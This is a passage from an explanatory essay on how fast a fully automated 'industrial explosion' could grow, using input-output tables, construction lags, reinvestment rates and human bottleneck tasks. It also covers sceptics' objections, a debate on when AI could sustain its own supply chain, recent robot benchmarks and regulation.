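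These comparisons are good evidence that the result is not specific to the United States, but they can't show whether the method is sound, since any flaw in it would affect all 18 countries alike.

### Production methods for an economy without workers

In the scenario so far, robots simply replace people in factories as they were in 2017. In the third part of the series, Binder works out what would happen if the owners redesigned production for cheap robots and very fast growth, still without new inventions.

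The simplest change is to stop building and buying things that only people need. Robots don't need offices, canteens or a payroll department, and a lorry that drives itself doesn't need a cab. Binder removes such items from the tables, industry by industry, cutting office buildings entirely and making vehicles and factory buildings 10% cheaper. It is harder to judge how much to cut from legal and accounting services, because an automated firm would still need audits and contracts, and Binder's figure there is a crude guess. With construction delays included, these changes raise growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Binder also adds the modest gain from better management described in the previous section.

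Industry could also grow faster by using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In the one-industry example, suppose a flimsier design costs $0.60 instead of $0.80 but loses 20% of its value each year instead of 10%. Today, a firm that borrows at 5% would reject it, because interest and wear would cost 15 cents a year, compared with 12 cents for the durable design. But if money could earn 50% a year elsewhere, the flimsy design would cost 42 cents a year and the durable one 48. Switching would raise the growth rate from 0.525 to 0.63 and shorten the doubling time from 1.3 years to 1.1.

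The logic is sound, but nobody knows how far real equipment could be pared down in this way. A foundation has to carry its load and a power cable has to carry its current, however soon the owner plans to replace them. For the upper estimates, Binder had the AI model Claude judge how much each type of equipment could be pared down, and no measurements support those judgements. More than half of the estimated gain comes from buildings.

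Firms would also use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage. At that price, a factory could buy less labour-saving machinery and use more robots for simple work. In Binder's model, half of all industries cut the equipment they need per dollar of output by more than half. The model relies on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines, which come from small changes in wages. Applying them to a 92% fall is a big extrapolation, and Binder warns against taking the numbers too seriously.

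### Going back to older factories

US input-output tables, which go back to 1947, offer evidence on the same question without relying on an elasticity. The country's maximum self-reproduction rate has more than halved since then. Over those decades firms replaced workers with machinery, so each worker produced more, but each dollar of output also needed more equipment. If labour became almost free, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a modern mill with few workers and a lot of machinery.

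Binder lets a computer choose the cheapest method for each product from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. To keep this realistic, each method must use supporting industries from its own year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter uses 1972 builders and law firms. Goods can be traded between years only if they are similar enough to compare, which is true for 97 of the 398 industries. Robots and computers always come from 2017.

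The comparison is most reliable for goods such as aluminium and electricity, which Binder can measure in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. For most machinery, Binder has to compare inflation-adjusted sales, and it is hard to separate a change in price from a change in quality. Some of the equipment industry has added since 1947 reduces pollution or makes products more consistent, and an economy that kept those benefits would give up part of the gain.

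The table shows the combined effect of the changes, assuming emergency rates of use for machines, central cost estimates for robots and computing, and construction as fast as Binder thinks AI could make it.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without offices and staff services | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour-intensive methods | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
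| Older methods for goods measured in physical units, without offices and staff services | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all comparable goods, with better management and shorter-lived equipment, without offices and staff services | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Binder still assumes that the economy reinvests everything and hasn't recalculated the effect of scarcer resources for the new methods. Binder is most confident about removing offices and staff services, and less sure of the effects of management, shorter-lived equipment and labour-intensive methods. The evidence is therefore much better for the bottom of the range than for the top. Without the less certain changes, growth is 0.88 a year with modern methods and 1.12 with the most comparable old ones.

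### What the tables can hide

Binder uses dollars to measure how fast machines could copy themselves, which may seem strange, especially since automation would transform prices. Binder does not convert the results into GDP for that reason, and argues that the tables are detailed enough to trace the tons of steel and kilowatt-hours behind the dollars.

Price levels do not affect the growth rate. If machines in the two-industry example doubled in price, each dollar of materials would need $4 of machines instead of $2, but each dollar of machines would need only $0.20 of materials instead of $0.40. The growth rate would still be 0.4.

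A bigger problem is that the Bureau reports total equipment and structures for only about 70 broad industries, so all the detailed industries within a broad one get the same average amount of capital per dollar of output. Suppose a broad electronics industry sells $90 of simple parts, which need $0.50 of equipment per dollar of output, and $10 of advanced chips, which need $5. The average is $0.95. If the electronics used in robots and data centres are half simple parts and half advanced chips by value, the true figure for them is $2.75, almost three times as much.

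Readers of the first part also expected chips to slow growth, because chip plants are complicated and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the total to limit growth, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that an economy could make up for slow construction by having a larger chip industry. However, Binder had not looked into this in detail and acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

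The equation assumes that production methods stay fixed, so the thousandth steelworks needs exactly what the first one did. Producing on a larger scale usually lowers costs, which would make growth faster than Binder calculates, while poorer ores would make it slower.

The method also assumes that American industry could make everything the country now imports, using American methods. This is reasonable for steel or cars, which the country already makes in large quantities. But a single Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, so the tables contain no American method for making them. The tables include the cost of such a machine but not the years its makers spent learning to build it. AI engineers might learn faster, but the equation doesn't estimate how long they would take.

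K leaves out stocks of materials and half-finished goods, which also have to double when the economy does. If the one-industry economy had to hold a month's output in stock, its growth rate would fall from 0.525 to about 0.48. Binder accounts for some of this in the third part by counting the time materials spend in production and transport.

Finally, the growth rates describe an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and today's mix is very different. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery makes up 1.1% of American output now but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from 4.7% to almost 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Before American industry could double every year, it would have to build the extra machine shops, steelworks and construction equipment using the much smaller capacity it has today.

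## Why the first doubling takes longer

An economy capable of doubling every year would not double in its first year, because most of today's machines do not help build more machines. Suppose an economy has 100 machines, of which 95 make consumer goods and five make machines. Each machine maker produces 0.7 new machines a year, every new machine is also a machine maker, and nothing wears out. If all 100 original machines were machine makers, the stock would double in a year. With only five, it grows by about five machines in the first year. The first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.5 and the third 1.2. Later doublings take about a year each, because nearly all the machines are then machine makers.

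The American economy would start from a similar position, with far too little machinery and metal production to grow fast. In the second part of the technical series, Binder estimates how long the rebuilding would take, first with a short formula and then with a model of 71 industries.

### Starting from a small automated sector

In the simple version, investors put a fixed share s of GDP each year into automated factories. Those factories reinvest everything they produce, so they grow at g, the maximum self-reproduction rate. The rest of the economy stays the same size. If K is the capital in the automated sector and Y is the GDP of the old economy, then:

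dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, K reaches (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1) after t years. Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. That takes capital worth v × Y, where v is the capital-output ratio, the value of capital per dollar of yearly output. Solving for t gives:

time to first doubling = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × v / s)

US spending on buildings, housing and equipment is about 13% of GDP, which Binder treats as a rough upper limit for s. At that share the first doubling takes about five years, and at 0.1% of GDP it takes about twelve. The formula gives similar times, 4.5 and 12.5 years, if g is 0.6 a year and v is 3.

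Cutting investment 130-fold therefore adds only about eight years. Each time s halves, the automated sector needs roughly one more doubling to reach the same size, which takes 1.2 years at this growth rate. The growth rate matters much more. If g were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the first doubling would take about seven years at the higher share and almost 23 years at the lower one.

Current spending on AI falls between the two shares. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about double that. The 2025 figure is a little over 1% of American GDP. Investing that amount in self-copying industry every year would make the first doubling take just over eight years, and investing twice as much would shorten it to about seven. But most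 of this money pays for data centres, which can't build steelworks.

The formula is too optimistic at the 13% end. It assumes that the old economy doesn't shrink, but if investors diverted all spending on buildings and equipment, nobody would replace what wears out there. It also assumes that every dollar invested buys the equipment an automated factory needs, but an economy that makes few machine tools can't suddenly supply many.

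### Rebuilding the economy industry by industry

Binder's larger model deals with both problems. It starts from what 71 American industries produce today and looks for the fastest route to the mix of industries that grows fastest. Three constraints apply throughout:

- No industry can produce more than its existing plants allow, though it can produce less or shut down.
- The supply of each product has to cover what other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, household consumption and all new construction.
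- An industry's capital can shrink only by wearing out.

Household consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels, and all other output goes into new capacity.

An imaginary planner decides at every moment how hard each industry should work and where to build. The planner's ultimate goal makes little difference. By the turnpike theorem, even a planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in twenty years would spend most of that time expanding machinery, metals and construction, and build shoe factories only near the end.

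Real investors have no such planner, so the model gives something close to the fastest possible transition. In Binder's account of a market transition, investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods rise at first. Idle factories start up again, and more people may work in factories while the boom lasts. High prices would draw resources to the right industries, but investors would also make mistakes that the model leaves out, such as building a robot plant before anyone had expanded the supply of motors.

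Of the four industries Binder plots, machinery and metals grow fastest, doubling within months because they start so small compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities take the longest. Energy is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare capacity to redirect to it, and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder measures the whole economy by its energy output because every industry needs energy.

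| Years until energy output reaches | 2× | 4× | 8× | Eventual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current machine use | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing at central cost, current machine use | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Robots and computing at central cost, emergency machine use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

At current machine use, the first doubling takes more than three times the eventual doubling time. By the third doubling, the economy is close to its fastest-growing mix. The cost of robots and computing adds only a few months.

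Running machines day and night saves far more time, and it shortens the first doubling most, probably because existing plants can raise output immediately by working longer hours. But there would be hardly any robots at the beginning, so people would have to work the night shifts until there were enough of them. In the emergency scenario, the number of robots passes 20 million only around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The first doubling therefore looks likely to take longer than 2.4 years, even without construction delays.

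The model also assumes that automation is mature from the first day and that investors respond immediately. Binder accepts that a slow start could add time. But the economy may already have shifted towards automation and machine building by the time AI can do every job, which would shorten the transition. Binder doesn't estimate either effect.

### Reusing existing buildings and machines

The United States already has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in industries that a fast-growing economy would need less of, such as housing and retail. Binder tested how much reusing this capital could help by letting the planner demolish it and recover part of its value as construction work, machinery or electronics for new plants. Even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large share, energy output doubled at most a few months sooner.

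One reason is that people are still using most of these buildings and machines. The planner can't close hospitals or shops without reducing consumption, which has to stay at today's level. Houses are also of little use for building a steelworks. Postponing purchases of durable goods, such as cars and refrigerators, makes a negligible difference because they are less than 2% of consumption.

Davidson and Hadshar expect more from existing factories. They think a shortage of new factories would limit robot production only once the number of robots exceeded what existing factories could make. This is compatible with Binder's result because they count robots, while Binder measures energy. Converting car plants could multiply the number of robots many times over without adding any power stations.

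### Waiting for construction

So far, every new plant has started work as soon as its owner paid for it. The construction lag is the delay between committing resources to a plant and the plant producing. In a simple model from the third part of Binder's series, each dollar of capital produces a dollars of new capital a year, and the new capital starts work only after the lag. The growth rate is then the value of g that solves:

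g = a × e^(−g × lag)

The exponential term is the size of the economy when builders started on the plants that open today, relative to its present size. Suppose the lag is half a year and a is 0.7, which would double the economy every year if there were no lag. If the economy were growing at 0.7 a year, it would have been 30% smaller half a year ago, and the plants opening now would support growth of only 0.49. Slower growth makes that gap smaller, and the two sides of the equation are equal at about 0.54. The doubling time is therefore 1.3 years instead of one.

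The next table gives doubling times in years for different lags and for machines that are two and four times as productive.

| New capital per dollar of capital each year (a) | No lag | Half a year | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.0 |

Without a lag, making machines twice as productive halves the doubling time. With a two-year lag, it shortens the doubling time by less than a third, from 2.0 years to 1.4, and halving it takes a fourfold improvement. This is because the faster the economy grows, the smaller it was, relative to its current size, when builders started the plants that are opening today, which cancels part of the gain. When the lag is long compared with the doubling time, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of machine productivity, a. Making machines twice as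 productive would halve the doubling time only if builders also worked twice as fast.

Lags also reduce growth by a larger percentage when growth is faster in the full input-output calculation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, after allowing for costlier mining and energy. At current machine use, growth falls 12%, from 0.51 to 0.45 a year. If machines run every hour of the week, growth falls 21%, from 1.20 to 0.95 a year.

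These lags are averaged over all the money spent on a factory, so they are shorter than the time from groundbreaking to opening. If a factory takes six months to build and the owner spends evenly throughout, the first money is spent six months before opening and the last just before it, so the average lag is three months. A six-month average lag therefore corresponds to a factory that takes about a year to build, which is within the range for factories today.

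Delays add more time during the transition than in steady growth. With emergency machine use and as much reinvestment as possible, the first doubling of energy output takes 2.4 years without a lag, 4.1 with a half-year lag and 5.6 with a one-year lag, so a one-year lag adds more than three years. This is probably because several rounds of construction have to happen in sequence. The economy has to expand its machine shops before it can equip new steelworks, and it needs the steel before it can build many power stations. The model slightly exaggerates the effect because it starts with nothing under construction, so no new plant opens until the first lag has passed.

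Binder thinks an overall lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for robots building around the clock. With that lag, the first doubling would take about four years. But robots would have to learn to build that fast, and the first power stations would be built before they had learned.

### How much output people reinvest

The figures above also assume that consumption stays fixed for years while output multiplies. People would be reinvesting more than 60% of output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long, and repeats the calculation with a limit on the share of output reinvested, which here includes replacing worn-out equipment. In this version, consumption still can't fall below today's level.

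| Years until energy output reaches 2× / 4×, emergency machine use | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvesting as much as possible | 2.4 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 6.0 | 5.6 / 7.8 |
| Reinvesting up to 50% | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
| Reinvesting up to 30% | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / over 10 |

At a 50% share with a half-year lag, the first doubling of energy output takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3, so output grows fourfold in 6.6 years. If it had doubled every year from the start, it would have grown almost a hundredfold in that time. Binder's essay uses a similar timetable, with four years for the first doubling of electricity and two for the next.

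Saving more barely speeds up the first doubling. With a half-year lag, reinvesting as much as possible instead of half shortens it by about two months, and reinvesting more than roughly 70% brings no further gain. When a family gives up restaurant meals, it frees cooks and kitchens, which can't make lathes. Most of the extra saving can't be put to good use until the industries that make machinery and power stations have grown. The reinvested share matters more after that. Lowering it from 50% to 30% lengthens the first doubling by about a quarter and the second by about two-fifths.

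Davidson and Hadshar's estimates, by contrast, implicitly assume that all output is reinvested. Davidson pointed this out in reply to a reader who thought their forecast too slow, noting that people today reinvest only about 20%. At that rate, robot doublings would take five times as long. A doubling that takes one year with full reinvestment would take five, and ten doublings would take 50 years.

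Even a factor of five may be too small, because much of today's reinvestment only replaces worn-out equipment. In the one-industry example from the previous section, each dollar of yearly output leaves $0.50 after materials, and replacing worn-out equipment costs $0.08. Reinvesting 20% of the $0.50 therefore leaves only $0.02 for growth. With $0.80 of equipment per dollar of output, the economy grows by 2.5% a year and doubles in 28 years, compared with 1.3 years if the full $0.50 is reinvested. The difference would be smaller if equipment lasted longer. Binder's 71-industry model gives a shorter doubling time. When 80% of GDP goes to consumption, energy output still doubles in just under six years, not counting any construction lag.

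The owners of automated industry would have good reason to save more than people do today, since a dollar invested would earn 50 cents or more a year. Economists often use the Ramsey model to work out how much they should save:

growth rate = (g − discount rate) / η

The discount rate measures how much people prefer benefits now to the same benefits later. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and estimates range from about 1 to 2. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this rule lowers growth at emergency machine use from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, so the economy doubles every 2.2 years. A discount rate of 10% and an η of 1.5 reproduce that result almost exactly. With the same discount rate, the doubling time would be 1.4 years if η were 1 and 2.8 years if η were 2.

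Binder doesn't trust this model, or any other, to predict saving during such rapid change. People could consume more because attractive new products appear, or because they fear they might not live to enjoy their savings. Competition between countries pushes them to save more. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will have more than twice the second's output after two years. A country that feared its rival would find it hard to keep consuming half its output.

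### Who would buy the output

One reader of the series asked why consumer demand doesn't rule out such growth. Firms produce things because somebody eventually wants them, and nobody needs a new car every other day. The reader argued that as long as people stay in control of the economy, it can't grow faster than their wants.

Another reader compared the economy to a video game in which a player lands on an alien planet and builds ever larger automated factories. The factories can keep doubling whether or not the planet's native animals want the products. The analogy shows, as Binder's equations do, that growth without consumers is physically possible, but it doesn't explain why human owners would want such growth. The second reader, when pressed on this, suggested arms races and projects to remake the world in line with a religion or ideology, which have no natural limit. The first reader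 accepted that these could happen but considered them special cases that ordinary economic growth wouldn't lead to.

According to Binder's essay, ordinary unmet wants could absorb the output of the whole transition and of the first fast doublings after it. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. That estimate excludes goods that cheap production would make newly affordable, such as custom-built mansions.

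That answer depends on who has money to spend. Most people who fall short of a wealthy American's living standard are poor, and full automation would take away their wages. Another reader shared this worry and added that the boom could push up interest rates and the prices of energy and raw materials while incomes from work were falling. People could buy what they need only if they owned part of the automated industry or if governments redistributed its income. Otherwise the buyers would be the industry's owners and states that want weapons.

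Investors would also have to expect those buyers to appear. During the first doubling, most of the extra output is machinery and power stations, which firms sell to one another. A firm that builds a steelworks to supply them is betting that someone will want steel in several years. If investors thought demand would run out after three doublings, they would stop expanding the machine-building industries before then, because those industries would soon have too much capacity. Weak demand is therefore a better reason to expect growth to slow after the first few doublings than to expect it not to start.

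## What happens if some work still needs people

All the growth rates given so far assume full automation. Without it, a shortage of workers would eventually limit growth again. Binder thinks there would still be room for twentyfold growth, while sceptics think the tasks that still need people would prevent an explosion.

### How one task can limit all the others

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and production takes 20 tasks, with five workers on each. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and do a hundred times as much of each as people did. Only people can do the last task, which is repairing the machines.

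If every product needs all 20 tasks in fixed proportions, five repairers can support only today's output. If the other 95 workers become repairers too, output rises twentyfold.

Firms usually have some way round a shortage. They could build sturdier machines, or scrap broken ones and keep spares. The better such alternatives work, the higher the elasticity of substitution. For 20 equally important tasks, the standard formula is:

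output = (average of x^r across the tasks)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/elasticity

Here x is how much of each task gets done compared with today. When the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.

| Substitution between tasks | Repairers stay at five | Freed workers become repairers | The same, with unlimited machine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed proportions) | 1× | 20× | 20× |
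| Hard (elasticity 0.5) | 17× | 83× | 400× |
| Moderate (elasticity 1) | 79× | 92× | No limit |
| Easy (elasticity 2) | 91× | 95× | No limit |

When substitution is easy, doing more of the other 19 tasks makes up for almost all the missing repairs, so it hardly matters whether the freed workers move into repair work. Most of the possible gain depends on that move when substitution is hard.

### Binder's twentyfold argument

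Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. By then, Binder expects, someone will probably have worked out how to automate it. This corresponds to the top row of the table, in the case where freed workers move to the remaining task. The argument is cautious about substitution but optimistic about how easily workers can switch tasks.

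Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings. If the first two take six years, as in Binder's timetable for electricity, and later ones take 12 to 20 months each, engineers would have eight to ten years to automate the last tasks. If they automated only half of the remaining work, output could double just once more. An economy that doubles every year would run short of people unless it also halved their share of the work each year.

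The limit on growth depends on how many people the remaining tasks employ, and the hardest tasks to automate may employ a lot. If the one task in 20 that still needs people employed 30% of workers instead of 5%, the freed workers would allow only about threefold growth. Only work in the expanding industries counts toward this limit, though. Binder points out that a machine economy has to automate construction, machining and assembly, but can grow just as fast without replacing doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

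The freed workers would also have to be willing and able to take the remaining jobs. If only half of the 95 became repairers, output would rise about tenfold. Jobs that take years to learn are a bigger difficulty. If each specialist can train one more every two years, the number of specialists doubles every two years. If production needs them, output can't keep doubling faster than that, however many people want to learn.

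Even with enough workers, growth would still depend on construction, energy and materials.

### Models of gradual automation

Binder's input-output model starts when machines can already do everything. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the transition to that point, in three linked parts:

- Investment in chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
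- More effective compute raises the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for them.
- Digital workers, people and capital together produce output, and the economy reinvests some of it in AI.

In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses how much to save and where to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Adjustment costs make it expensive to add chips or other equipment quickly, so the planner spreads investment out. Construction delays in Binder's model have a similar effect, but *GATE* doesn't model individual industries, so it can't show a shortage of machine tools or steel.

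Epoch AI modelled two extreme cases for workers. In one, people who lose their jobs to AI move smoothly to tasks that machines can't yet do. In the other, they leave the workforce for good. Binder's twentyfold argument depends on something close to the first case. Users of the model can also choose how easily tasks substitute for one another, add a resource such as land that investment can't increase, and have investors start out unsure how much computing power automation will take. The model then calculates year-by-year paths for output, consumption, investment and the share of tasks automated. These paths are only as reliable as the chosen settings.

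*GATE*'s main weakness for modeling an industrial explosion is that it doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks. In the model, more computing power automates both, but a real economy also has to build robots and teach them to handle objects. *GATE* could therefore show physical work being automated too early.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed three arguments for explosive growth, which they defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%, against nine objections. One of their arguments is that if AI took over many tasks within a few years, the one-time gain alone could push growth past that threshold for a while, even without full automation or lasting fast growth.

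Another argument concerns the cost of adding AI workers. With no technological progress and a labour share of 0.7, their model grows by more than 30% a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000

By one estimate, the hardware to match one human worker cost about $15,000, so saving 20% of output would be enough. This estimate uses the same figure for the brain's computing power as Binder's. If matching a worker took ten times as much computing, the economy would have to save all its output. The formula also assumes that an AI worker can replace a person at any task, so the objection that some tasks would still need people remains unanswered.

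### Why sceptics expect the remaining tasks to matter

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) replies to Erdil and Besiroglu and to Davidson's 2021 report. The essay accepts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but rejects the idea that growth could stay at 30% a year for long. One objection is that models of explosive growth depend on a precise assumption. Growth can continue indefinitely if doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output, but it eventually fades if output rises by even slightly less.

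This is correct, but "eventually" can be a long time. Suppose people's work has a 5% share in a Cobb-Douglas economy and the stock of machinery starts out doubling every year. Ignoring wear, the doubling time would still be only 1.4 years after the stock had grown a thousandfold. With a 20% share, it would be almost four years.

The essay's stronger objection assumes that machine-made goods can't easily replace what still takes human work. It quotes the economist Charles Jones, who argues that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". As machines make some goods cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever still takes human work. This is Baumol's cost disease, and it explains why televisions have become cheap while childcare has become expensive. The essay also quotes Philippe Aghion and colleagues, whose model can produce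 steady growth, with much of the income still going to workers, even when AI has automated nearly everything.

Cost disease may slow GDP more than it slows industry. If people spent most of their money on childcare and live music, steel output could double many times while GDP grew much less. Binder accepts that human services would become relatively expensive but notes that this doesn't stop factories from multiplying. The essay's examples are mainly human services, such as a barista in Washington who earns several times as much as an average worker in India, although machines can already pour coffee. A steelworks doesn't need baristas, but it would be held up by a shortage of people who can repair its furnaces.

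Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, draws a similar distinction between two kinds of work. Output can't outgrow bottleneck work indefinitely unless the value of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, moving goods and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay at a fixed level without holding back the rest. Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because any that only people did would become valuable enough to be worth automating as everything else expanded. Output then grows as fast as computing power.

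The proof supports Binder's expectation that someone will automate the last tasks, because a shortage of people would make automating them very profitable. But Restrepo assumes that AI can do any job, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The model includes physical work only by counting energy along with computing. The result describes where the economy ends up, and a bottleneck could still delay growth for decades.

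### Whether AI could run its own supply chain

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated a stricter test in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. They discussed when AI systems could keep their own population growing even if every human died. AI and robots would have to run the mines, power stations and chip plants, and repair everything that broke.

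Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it will happen within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

They disagree partly about what robots lack. Cotra thinks today's robots mostly have good enough bodies but need better control. Binder agrees, and points out that people have used remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to build underwater and perform surgery. So mechanical hands can already do difficult work with a skilled operator. This history is a weaker answer to Lee's concern about cost and repairs, because remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't economical, even with excellent software. Lee allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most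 tasks, perhaps using equipment redesigned with bigger knobs.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks it could take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because chip production is so profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by reading and by trial and error.

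Unlike in Lee's example, the experts in an industrial explosion would still be there to teach AI systems and other people. But they would have to pass on their knowledge as fast as new plants opened, and Binder's freed workers couldn't take those jobs immediately.

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire people for the rest. This is compatible with Binder's argument, since people doing 1% of the work would leave room for hundredfold growth. But Lee adds that someone has to be at the right mine in Chile when the robot gets stuck. If a miner has to wait on site all day to do five minutes' work, automating 99% of the job saves very little labour. The saving depends on how many machines one person can look after, and one person could look after more in a dense cluster of factories than at scattered mines or telephone poles.

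Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks future ones might need only thousands, but Lee rejects this. The difference matters less for growth than for self-sufficiency. If an automated industry needed 40 million people at first, a tenfold expansion would need 400 million, still a small part of the world's workforce of more than three billion.

A reader of one scenario of rapid AI-driven growth asked what would happen if robots lagged behind. The scenario's writers replied that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to robots that can build and run mines, power stations and chip plants. Someone with long experience of industrial sites disagreed, saying that even basic factory tasks can need specialists and that folding sheet metal is very difficult for a machine to learn. Even if the robots worked, permits and deliveries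 of raw materials would add years. This person expected an industrial robotics company founded today to need until about 2040 to mature.

The writers' reply is plausible for planning and engineering, which draw on the same skills as research. It's less plausible for tasks that depend on touch, where AI systems have far less data to learn from. Tests of current robots show the same gap.

### What robots can do in late 2026

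In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning images and instructions into robot movements. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, humanoid robots used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed and put them into sorted containers. A second model kept track of the overall job. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but the company didn't disclose how many trials it ran or how fast the robots worked.

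If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket and a robot handles one a minute, it fails about once every 25 minutes. One person could probably look after several such robots, but the factory would still need people. Sorting brackets is also one of the easier jobs in a car plant.

Google DeepMind's success rates for its previous model, from July, vary widely by task. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in, 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 32% for a task with a dustpan. In the company's laboratory tests, the November model's success rates were 30–100% higher than those of an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task.

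General-purpose language models can now control robots too. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave such models a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

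OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43. Astra never failed at fitting parts onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, the task closest to factory work. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine and left it there, and all the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Soft and awkwardly shaped objects remain difficult, even in a simulation where nothing wears out.

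Learning a new task from five attempts is good evidence for Cotra's view that general skills will transfer to physical work. The results are still far from full automation, and nobody can work out from them what share of industrial work robots could do. They also don't settle Lee's question about repairs, because a simulation can't test durability and Google DeepMind has published no long-run figures from the Mercedes-Benz trial.

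### Regulation and deliberate restraint

Governments could also reserve some work for people even when machines can do it. If the law required a licensed operator at every power station, the supply of operators would limit growth just as a technical bottleneck would. A government could ease this limit by changing the law, but it could also choose not to.

Binder expects regulation to slow the explosion without stopping it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build their factories in neighboring states. If the United States abstained and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base, and with output doubling every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation could prevent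 explosive growth, but only with lasting global coordination, which falling AI training costs would make harder.

These arguments are strongest for software, which is easy to copy and move. They are weaker for factories, mines and power stations, which are large and visible and take years to build. Binder believes that an automated economy could grow almost anywhere, but it would at first depend on Dutch lithography machines to make advanced chips. A few governments could therefore slow the rest of the world considerably by restricting exports, at least until other countries learned to make the equipment.

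The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that existing institutions could cope with explosive growth. China grew by around 10% a year for long periods, but from a low base. The foundation's essay compares 30% annual growth in a rich economy to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds. It argues that anyone who expects such growth must also expect widespread violations of property rights and a change of political system. This is more an argument that explosive growth would be disruptive than that it won't happen, although people who foresaw the disruption would have a reason to vote against it.

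Binder gives less weight to ordinary delays in adopting new technology, calling a few years "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over when human-level AI will arrive. That is fair for a forecast of when the explosion begins, but a delay of a few years matters much more to a country whose rival adopts the technology first.

### Possible and likely

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, was right to separate what is possible from what is likely. Input-output tables can show that steelworks and machine shops could double in a year, but not whether robots will learn to fold sheet metal or whether voters will allow the factories.

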